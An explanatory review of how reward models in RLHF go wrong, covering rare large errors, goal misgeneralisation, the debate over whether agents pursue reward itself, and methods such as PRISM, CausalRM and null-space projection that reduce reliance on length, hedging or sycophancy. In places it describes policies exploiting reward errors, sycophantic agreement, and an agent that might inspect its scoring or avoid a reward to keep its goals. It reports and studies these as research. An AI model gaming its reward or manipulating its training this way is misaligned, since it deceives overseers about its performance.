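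*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model without new judgements by giving more weight to existing comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. This improved the final policies on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. The paper also shows that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data. For example, a reward model too simple to match the true reward everywhere may make its errors where the training data are sparse, and the policy may later move there.

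### Why a small average error is not enough

Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for reward models in general. Lamparth and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a limit on a reward model's expected error cannot generally guarantee low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

A reward model can have a low average error and still make large errors on rare responses. Suppose it scores every response correctly except one, which makes up one in 10,000 of the responses in the data and is scored 10 points too high. The average error is only 0.001 points. If that response is truly 5 points worse than the others, which are all about equal, the model scores it 5 points higher than them. A policy that maximises the score will always choose it and lose 5 points of true reward.

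A small enough average error would rule this out if no response were too rare. If every response makes up at least a fraction $q$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, then no error can exceed $\varepsilon/q$, and the highest-scoring response is at most $2\varepsilon/q$ worse than the best one. In the example, that limit is 20 points. When responses are long, almost every one has a tiny probability, so the limit is too loose to be useful.

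A KL penalty reduces the danger but does not remove it. At β = 1, a 5-point advantage multiplies the bad response's relative probability by about 148, and the policy chooses it 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the policy chooses it 69% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues note that methods that restrict the policy have failed in analyses by Fluri and colleagues and by Kwa and colleagues (2024), although Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for one such method.

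Tests of real reward models also show that accuracy only partly predicts downstream performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark predicted performance in best-of-N selection well. In reinforcement learning, a good score was necessary but not sufficient for good results, which also depended on the training set-up. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

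A reward model's ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but a mistake about two responses that the policy never produces may do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors can even help policy-gradient training. It proposes versions of accuracy that account for the harm of each mistake. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

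### Correct rewards and wrong goals

A better reward model would not help when a policy misreads a correct reward. The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used it in 2022 to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recounts, the agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin usually was. The two goals produced the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards.

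*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses how rarely a proxy and the intended goal must differ in training for a policy to learn the proxy. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 of average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce it. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes after training, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of these by going to the corner, its average loss is more than 0.72.

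The theorem shows only that misgeneralisation can happen. A mouse that looks for the cheese also does well in training, and the learner's inductive bias determines which of the two policies it learns.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training mazes that maximise the policy's regret. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. They prove that near-optimal training of this kind prevents goal misgeneralisation within the set of available mazes. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random mazes but still failed in some cases.

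The method needs a correct reward in the unusual mazes, but a learned reward model may be least reliable there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that even hand-written rewards can be wrong in those mazes.

### Which correlate the policy learns

Cruz and colleagues tested whether a feature's extractability (how easily a classifier can read it from the pretrained model) also affects what a policy learns. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the reward favoured a positive continuation if the rating was above six and a negative one otherwise. In the basic version of the training data, the word "review" appeared after the rating in every prompt with a rating above six and in no others. The reward was correct throughout, but a policy could earn it by using either the rating or the word.

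The researchers then tested the policy on prompts where the rating and the word disagreed. Across several such tasks, policies earned more reward on these prompts when the real feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one.

Some training runs also included prompts that contained the spurious feature without the real one. When the real feature was easiest to extract, the policy did well on such prompts at test time even if it hadn't trained on any. On harder tasks, it did well only when they made up 1%, 5% or as much as 50% of the training prompts.

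Policies that learned to ignore the spurious cue did not always learn the real rule. Training never included prompts with the real feature but not the spurious one. On these prompts, more counterexamples clearly helped in the rating task but not in most of the others. In the hardest task, a high share of counterexamples made the policy worse on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, because the real feature had become rare.

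The study excluded runs in which the policy did badly on prompts with neither feature, and it tested only one pair of features at a time. A larger version of GPT-2 gave similar results, but there appears to be no published replication on a current language model.

In a newer and much broader experiment, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained image-based agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents were then trained on a different object. After training, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. One score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

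Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, which matches earlier findings about this kind of network. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the new object did not have. If the new object shared a feature with the first, the agent valued that feature more and the new object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have.

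The linear model described earlier suggests that this happens because training has little left to correct once one feature is enough to earn the reward, so a second feature gains little credit. Brown and Young note that their finding is consistent with gradient starvation, in which dominant features suppress the learning of others. Language models also go through several stages of training, but they may not follow the same pattern as small networks in an 8-by-8 maze.

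### Whether trained agents pursue reward itself

If an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, it might also learn to pursue the reward signal itself, and try to control the signal whenever that is easier than doing the task. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this doesn't follow from how reinforcement learning works. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the trained agent's goals depend on which computations those were.

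An agent rewarded for leaving a maze needs to distinguish exits from walls to choose well, so training strengthens the parts of its network that do this. The agent has no similar need to represent the place in the computer's memory where the reward is stored, even though the stored value goes up every time it finds the exit. Turner also compares training to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but did not make fitness their goal. Selecting agents for something therefore doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it.

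Critics reply that if one policy gets more reward than another, that is already a strong reason to expect training to find it. Turner answers that reinforcement learning only updates an agent on experiences it has had. Suppose an agent has often received a reward of 1 for reaching raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it never tries the blueberry, the larger reward cannot change it. A sophisticated agent might even avoid the blueberry on purpose because it foresees that the reward would change its goals and lead it to reach fewer raspberries.

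One critic objects that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward, and would therefore go for the blueberry. The critic expects EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, to do this, though no experimental result is given. Another reply is that such systems also choose plans using a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward. The critic agrees, but expects training to correct the estimate.

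The disagreement is therefore partly about algorithms. An agent that explicitly searches for plans with high predicted reward is more likely to pursue reward than one that repeats what worked before. Turner expects trained agents to have reward as a secondary goal.

The maze experiments fit Turner's claim that an agent's history shapes its goals, but they are weak evidence about reward-seeking. Those agents saw only an image of the maze and could not observe or alter the reward signal. A more capable agent might investigate how it is scored, either because it pursues the score itself or because knowing the scoring rules helps it complete the task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need situations where the agent knows that a higher score and the intended result require different actions.

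## Methods that reduce reliance on a known feature

When developers know that a reward model gives too much credit to a feature such as length, they can change the comparisons it learns from, the loss it minimises, or the finished model. Most of these methods need information that the original comparisons lacked, such as the feature's name, examples of it, or a list of what makes an answer good.

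### Adding the feature to the losing answer

Counterfactual data augmentation creates new comparisons in which the unwanted feature appears in the worse answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried it on the five features they had measured. They searched the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The chosen answer remained the preferred one, so a reward model trained on the new pair learns to prefer, for example, a good answer in plain language to a bad answer full of jargon. They fine-tuned the reward models on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

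Average miscalibration, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The benefit varied a great deal by feature:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
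| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

In the new pairs, the losing answer always has the feature, so the method assumes that the reward model should favour it less. This assumption was wrong for structure, which the models already favoured about as often as people did, and for sycophancy, which they favoured slightly less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection.

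This can easily happen. The structured answer had won about 655 of every 1,000 Skywork pairs in which only one answer was structured. For every 1,000 such pairs, adding 310 in which the structured answer loses would make wins and losses equal. With more than 310, a model that used only structure would learn to penalise it.

### Changing one cause of quality at a time

Developers can name the features a reward model should reward instead of those it should ignore. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash which attributes determine the quality of an answer to each prompt. For a question about the causes of global warming, these included accuracy and conciseness. They call such a list a causal rubric.

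The language model then rewrote existing answers, changing one attribute at a time. It improved some answers and made others worse, and the better version in each pair was labeled as preferred in the training data. If the language model adds a factual error to a good answer without changing its length or tone, only accuracy can explain the preference. The comparisons therefore separate accuracy from features that usually accompany it, including those nobody has listed.

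This method works only if the language model correctly identifies what makes an answer good. With a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 87.8% to 85.2%. Replacing the rubrics with five superficial attributes, including emoji and length, made performance significantly worse. The trained reward models were two to three points more accurate on RewardBench than the language models that wrote their data, so they did more than copy those models' judgements. They could still inherit a mistaken rubric. For example, if the language model listed a confident tone as a cause of quality, the new data would teach the reward model to value it.

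### Training on ties

A tie between two equally good answers that differ in length or style is direct evidence that the difference should earn no reward. Such pairs are hard to find when nobody knows which features to vary. Srivastava and colleagues solve this by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. In one example, the question is about two standards for connecting computer equipment, and both answers are about the themes of a seventeenth-century play. Neither answer is useful, so the reward model should score them equally.

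The loss for a tie between answers A and B is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = r(x, A) - r(x, B)$$

This loss term is smallest when the scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and 1.55 for a gap of 3. The researchers add it to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with equal weight. The paper's printed formula gives the term the opposite sign, which would push the scores apart, but this is presumably a misprint. Of the new examples, the researchers keep only those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

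A reward model could satisfy these ties by learning to recognise irrelevant answers and give them all the same low score, while still rewarding length in relevant ones. One irrelevant answer may also be worse than another, for instance if it contains something harmful.

The combined method nevertheless reduced reliance on length. In 761 RewardBench pairs, the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. A reward model trained on rubrics and ties ranked 83.2% of these pairs correctly, compared with 63.5% for a standard one. A model trained with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions, ranked 67.7% correctly. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ties and how much from the rewritten answers. The researchers also tried ties between paraphrases and between answers rewritten to match in quality, but ties based on unrelated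 questions gave the best average on RewardBench.

Those results are for models that read both answers together. The method also raised the RewardBench accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models from 79.1% to 85.5%, but RRM reached 83.5% and did better on the difficult chat questions.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to label answers from Gemma 2 9B, then trained that model on the labels with DPO. A standard benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, measured how often the resulting policies won:

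| Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Rubrics and ties | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

ODIN learns separate rewards for length and quality. The policy trained with it wrote about half as much as the others and won less often even after the adjustment for length, so shorter answers are not necessarily better. The policy trained with rubrics and ties wrote answers only 4% shorter than the one trained with the standard reward model, and its advantage came mostly from scoring above the benchmark's prediction for answers of that length.

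### Penalising the feature in the loss

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the loss and leave the comparisons as they are. Their method, PRISM, needs a list of unwanted features and a way to score each one. Simple rules measure length and word variety, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Including helpfulness on this list is odd, since it is a large part of what people want from a chatbot.

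If $\Phi_j(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on feature $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l)\big)^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one, and $\omega_j$ sets how large a difference in feature $j$ must be to count. $K$ is 1 when the two answers have the same features and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting $K$ means pairs with similar features need a larger score gap to reach the same loss. Training therefore gives more weight to comparisons that the listed features cannot explain. The effect is small at the settings used, where $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For a score gap of 1, a pair with identical features produces a gradient about 7% larger than a pair with very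 different features, and the difference never exceeds about 11% for any score gap.

The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and a listed feature within a batch of training examples. This can overcorrect when good answers tend to have more of the feature. Suppose the reward is $w_q$ times quality plus $w_l$ times length, both measured in standard deviations, and quality and length have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance between reward and length is then $0.5\,w_q + w_l$, which is zero only if $w_l = -0.5\,w_q$. A reward model that removed the correlation completely would therefore have to penalise length, but it would look unbiased in a test that measured only correlation.

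A batch usually contains answers to many different prompts, so reducing the correlation between length and reward across the batch may not reduce it among answers to the same prompt. *One Bias After Another* tested a correction by Huang and colleagues that removes the overall correlation after training. On general instructions, the average size of the correlation across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the comparison that matters for training a policy, it rose slightly, from about 0.10 to 0.116. PRISM's penalty also pools prompts and may have the same weakness.

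With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for standard training and 87.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences in content and style, it averaged 71.0%, less than a point above the next model. At the hardest level it scored 46.9%, while one competitor reached 53.0%. The RM-Bench competitors had different training data, so these score gaps don't isolate the effect of the loss.

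Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's reward was almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench. In policy tests using best-of-8 selection and DPO with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, PRISM produced higher win rates than standard training, RRM and ODIN, with answers of moderate length.

### Separating causal from non-causal representations

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid naming any feature. Their method, CausalRM, splits the network's representation of a response into a causal part, which should contain what determines human preferences, and a non-causal part, which should contain everything else, such as length or flattery. Only the causal part affects the score.

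Four pressures shape the division during training:

- The ordinary preference loss makes the causal part predict people's choices.
- A penalty on the amount of information in the causal part discourages it from keeping unnecessary detail.
- A second network has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so that neither becomes empty.
- An adversary, a small network, tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal part. The main network trains in the opposite direction, to make that prediction fail.

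The method assumes that whatever predicts the choices in the data also causes them. If longer answers nearly always win, the adversary would detect length in the non-causal part, and training would tend to remove it from there. Reconstruction still requires information about length, which would then have to go into the causal part, where it can affect the reward. The information penalty discourages this only if length adds little to the prediction. When quality and length predict the choices equally well, the penalty favours whichever takes less information to represent, which may well be length.

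The researchers nevertheless report that CausalRM was less sensitive to length and sycophancy than other methods. They also used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies for mathematics and open-ended dialogue against its scores, and report consistently better results than with earlier reward models. This may be because quality predicts some choices in these datasets that length doesn't, so training can separate the two.

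### Removing a direction from a trained model

Null-space projection corrects a reward model after training. It assumes that the network represents a feature along one direction, so adding more of the feature to a response moves its representation in that direction. *One Bias After Another* finds this direction from examples with and without the feature. For length, the examples are verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems. For hedging, they are the same answers with and without an opening expression of doubt.

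The direction is the difference between the two groups' average representations, scaled to length one:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-} \rVert}$$

The method then removes the part of each response's representation $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and setting α = 0.5 removes half. To remove several features at once, the researchers first make the features' directions perpendicular and then subtract the component along each one.

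An invented example in two dimensions shows the effect. The average verbose solution has the representation (4, 5) and the average concise one (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $p$ is (0.6, 0.8). The reward model's final weights $u$ are (2, 1), so a response's score is twice its first number plus its second:

| Answer | Representation $h$ | Component along $p$ | Original score | $h_{\text{null}}$ | New score |
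|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
| Verbose and correct | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 11 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
| Verbose and wrong | (3, 4) | 5 | 10 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The original model scores the verbose wrong answer well above the concise correct one. After the projection, the two correct answers tie and both score higher than the wrong one. At α = 0.5, the verbose wrong answer would still outscore the concise correct one, 5 to 3.

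If the final layer is linear, as in this example, changing its weights once, from $u$ to $u - \alpha\,(u^\top p)\,p$, gives the same result. Here the new weights are (0.8, −0.6). The projection removes the effect of $p$ on the score whether the original model rewarded or penalised that direction, so one procedure can repair opposite biases.

#### Length, hedging and position

The researchers applied this to the five reward models whose biases they had measured. Each cell gives the result before and after the projection. The position column gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions, for multiple-choice mathematics questions:

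| Reward model | Verbose correct solution beats the incorrect one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) | Variation with position (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% / 46.6% | 9.4 / −3.6 | 27.7 / 4.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% / 75.9% | 30.6 / −1.5 | 17.2 / 16.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% / 81.4% | 23.1 / 1.8 | 7.8 / 6.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% / 75.5% | 22.6 / 0.5 | 10.8 / 7.9 |
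| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% / 69.8% | 27.1 / 0.8 | 7.6 / 7.7 |

Projecting out length lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions and raised the other models' accuracy, which fits their opposite biases. Without the length signal, DeBERTa did no better than chance, because the projection cannot add mathematical knowledge the model lacked. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

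After the projection, the penalty for hedging almost disappeared in every model. In some cases, the models' knowledge then had more influence on their preferences. Before the projection, on one set of general knowledge questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer 98.8% of the time when it could identify that answer and 87.2% when it couldn't. Afterward, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. On mathematics, the difference after the projection was much smaller, at 59.9% and 50.8%.

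Position bias fell sharply only in DeBERTa. The other models improved slightly or not at all on the mathematics questions, so one direction per position seems to capture only part of the bias.

Removing the full component can also remove useful information. Removing the directions for low, medium and high stated confidence raised the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's preferred label and its own correctness from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5, but full removal (α = 1) lowered it to 0.10. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal worked better, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. Developers therefore need some labelled data to choose the removal strength.

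Removing several directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' statistical test for harm allowed a loss of up to five points, which is large compared with the differences between leading reward models.

#### Sycophancy and model style

Projection fails for sycophancy because helpful and harmful agreement share a direction. The researchers removed the direction that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing. On mixed reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong on its own and the user suggested the right answer, its agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI-Llama-8B's helpful agreement fell from 78.0% to 19.6% on the same tasks, while its harmful agreement hardly changed there and increased on mathematics.

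A reward model should reward agreement with a user when the user's suggestion is right, so it has to combine agreement with evidence about the answer. Subtracting one fixed direction removes agreement whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Subtracting a length direction, in contrast, can leave the correctness of a solution in the rest of the representation, as in the two-dimensional example.

The researchers tested this explanation by training a linear classifier to separate two groups of representations, removing the direction it used, and training another classifier on what remained. The table gives the range across the five reward models of a measure (the area under the ROC curve) on which 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance:

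| Groups to separate | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| One answer position and the others | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Styles of language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The classifiers could only weakly separate harmful from helpful agreement, which supports the explanation for sycophancy. The evidence on model style is less clear. *One Bias After Another* argues that removing a single direction cannot work because style is mixed with content and comes from many sources that depend on the prompt. But removing one direction brought the separation of styles close to chance in four of the five models, much as it did for position. The paper reports no rewards after a projection for style, so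 it does not show experimentally that the method would fail.

### Prior knowledge and tests on policies

The methods require different knowledge in advance, and the researchers tested them under different amounts of optimisation:

| Method | What developers must know or supply | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | The feature's name, and that the model should like it less | Rewritten pairs and RewardBench, no policy |
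| Causal rubrics and ties | The causes of quality for each prompt | Policies trained with DPO |
| PRISM | The features' names and a way to score them | Policies trained with DPO |
| CausalRM | No names, but data in which only real causes keep predicting choices | Policies trained with PPO |
| Null-space projection | Examples with and without the feature | Best-of-64 selection, no trained policy |

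It is often easier to supply examples of a feature than to define it. A developer can collect long and short answers without deciding how much length is worth. But a direction found in one kind of text may not suit another. For best-of-64 selection on general instructions, the researchers built a new length direction from the longest and shortest answers to 293 other prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

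With that direction removed, four of the five reward models selected answers that won between 51.5% and 54.4% of length-adjusted comparisons with the original models' choices. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figure was 46.2%. In a similar test on mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

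Best-of-N is a mild test because selecting from 64 answers gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, and reinforcement learning often goes much further. DPO changes the policy, but in these experiments the reward model only labelled a set of sampled answers. In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's new answers throughout training, which gives the policy more chances to find remaining errors, including reliance on features that the repair didn't target.

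## Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Features of an answer tend to change together. Expressing doubt takes words, for example, so a correction that makes a policy write shorter answers may also make it sound more certain. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where developers reduce a reward's reliance on one spurious feature and the policy trained on the corrected reward shifts on another spurious feature, with no gain in true reward.

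Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses, but the responses the policy produces may combine features differently. A correction can therefore remove a bias on the test responses and still have an unwanted effect on the policy.

### Measuring and removing reliance

Lamparth and colleagues measure how much a reward relies on each feature by linear regression. If $\Phi$ is the list of a response's feature values and $r$ is its score, the linear reliance on the audit distribution is

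$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\, r]$$

These are the coefficients of the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the score. To remove feature $i$, developers subtract its term:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If a score is 0.5 times length plus 0.3 times confidence plus a part unrelated to either, its reliance is 0.5 on length and 0.3 on confidence. Correcting for length reduces the first to 0 and leaves the second at 0.3. This always holds on the audit distribution, so an audit of length on the same responses is certain to show that the correction worked.

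The reliance depends on both the reward and the audit responses. In one simulated case, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that contained both length and its square. The reliance on length was 1.0 when the audit responses had average length, but −1.4 when they were much shorter, because extra length lowers the score in that range. With the average-length responses, the correction therefore penalised length, which lowered the true reward of the optimised policy. With the shorter responses, it rewarded length, which raised the true reward.

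### Possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy optimised against the original reward with the one optimised against the corrected reward. They look at the change in average true reward and at the change in the average of every spurious feature other than the target:

| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
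|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. It can also happen because the feature carries real information about quality, in which case weakening the correction only reduces the damage. Developers can distinguish the two causes by trying several strengths and checking whether any improves the true reward.

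### An invented example with length and confidence

This invented example uses a formula from Lamparth and colleagues. Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal under the reference policy, each with mean zero and variance one. Their correlation is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The reward gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.

The exact solution for the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. When the reference policy is normal with covariance $\Sigma$ and the reward is linear with weights $c$, the result is another normal distribution with the same covariance and a mean of $\Sigma c/\beta$. With β = 1, the means become

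$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A length penalty of 2 changes the weight on length from 1 to −1 and reverses both shifts. Now add accuracy as a third feature, which has no weight in this reward but is what people want. Suppose its correlation is 0.3 with length and zero with confidence:

| Length penalty | Average length | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
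|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The penalty of 2 makes the policy more confident than the reference policy, even though the reward gives confidence no weight. Confidence rises because the reference policy's shorter answers are also its more confident ones. The penalty also makes the policy less accurate.

A penalty of 1 exactly removes the reliance on length, and the policy returns to the reference policy's behaviour. This already counts as harmful substitution under the definitions above, because confidence is higher and accuracy is lower than without the penalty. The definitions don't distinguish a policy that develops a new fault from one that loses an accidental benefit of the old bias.

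Lamparth and colleagues describe the penalty as redirecting optimisation pressure from one feature to another. In this linear example, however, the reward's weight on confidence stays at zero. Something closer to redirection happens if developers train to a fixed KL divergence rather than with a fixed β. Suppose length and confidence are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 1. With β = 1, both averages rise by 1 and the divergence is 1. If the developers remove length from the reward and keep β the same, confidence still rises by 1, but the divergence is 0.5. If they then lower β until the divergence is 1 again, confidence rises by 1.41.

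### The same effect in classifiers

Researchers had already seen a related effect in image classifiers. Li and colleagues (2023) named it Whac-a-Mole, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives the conditions under which it happens in a linear model with one real feature and several spurious ones, called shortcuts. Each feature has a strength, which is added to a total when the feature points to the correct class and subtracted when it doesn't. The classifier is right when the total is positive.

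Suppose the real feature has a strength of 1 and two shortcuts have strengths of 1 and 1.5. When only the stronger shortcut points to the wrong answer, the total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the classifier is right. Training it to ignore the weaker shortcut lowers the total to −0.5, so it gets the answer wrong. The weaker shortcut had happened to offset the stronger one, as the preference for length did in the previous example.

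Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst group of inputs never falls as developers remove more shortcuts. In the example, the total for inputs where both shortcuts mislead rises from −1.5 to −0.5. Developers don't have to remove every shortcut, because the classifier is right on every group once the real feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the accuracy changes.

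These guarantees assume that the edited training examples keep their correct labels. Alavi shows that, if the training data contain no other noise, a single edit that accidentally reverses the real feature can make the classifier rely entirely on the remaining shortcuts. The guarantees also don't carry over to policies. Unlike a classifier, which labels the inputs it is given, a policy produces its own responses, and removing a spurious feature from its reward changes which responses it produces.

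### A length penalty on a language model

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution occurs in RLHF. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback for 600 steps, with scores from an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. From each score they subtracted λ points per 100 tokens of the response. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. The table gives the averages at the two ends of this range:

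| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Separation of correct from incorrect answers by stated confidence (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean stated confidence carries no information. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution.

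The policy was already overconfident without the penalty, stating an average confidence of 0.80 while answering 56% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. The penalty made this worse. It raised stated confidence slightly and lowered accuracy by much more.

#### Possible explanations

The experiment doesn't show why confidence rose. One explanation is that the reward model gives confident answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* found that hedging lowers the score of a correct answer, and a length penalty lowers it further because hedging adds words. Another is that the original model's shorter answers were already more confident, as in the invented example. Researchers could test this by training a policy on the length penalty alone. If confidence rose just as much, the penalty could explain the rise without the reward model's bias toward confident answers.

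Accuracy may have fallen because the model had fewer words in which to work out an answer, rather than because it became overconfident. That would fit the unchanged MMLU results, since a multiple-choice test needs only a letter. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often makes reasoning models perform worse. If the shorter responses are the cause, the loss of accuracy is mainly overcorrection, with a change in confidence alongside it. The classification would stay the same, because it depends only on what changed, not on why.

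The penalty was also strong. At λ = 8, the penalty for about 30 extra tokens equaled the average gain in score that Wang and colleagues measured when they added false details to answers scored by a Skywork model of the same size. The experiment shows that a length penalty can have this effect in one small model with one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed penalties instead of estimating the reward model's reliance on length, so the experiment doesn't show what a penalty matched to that reliance would do.

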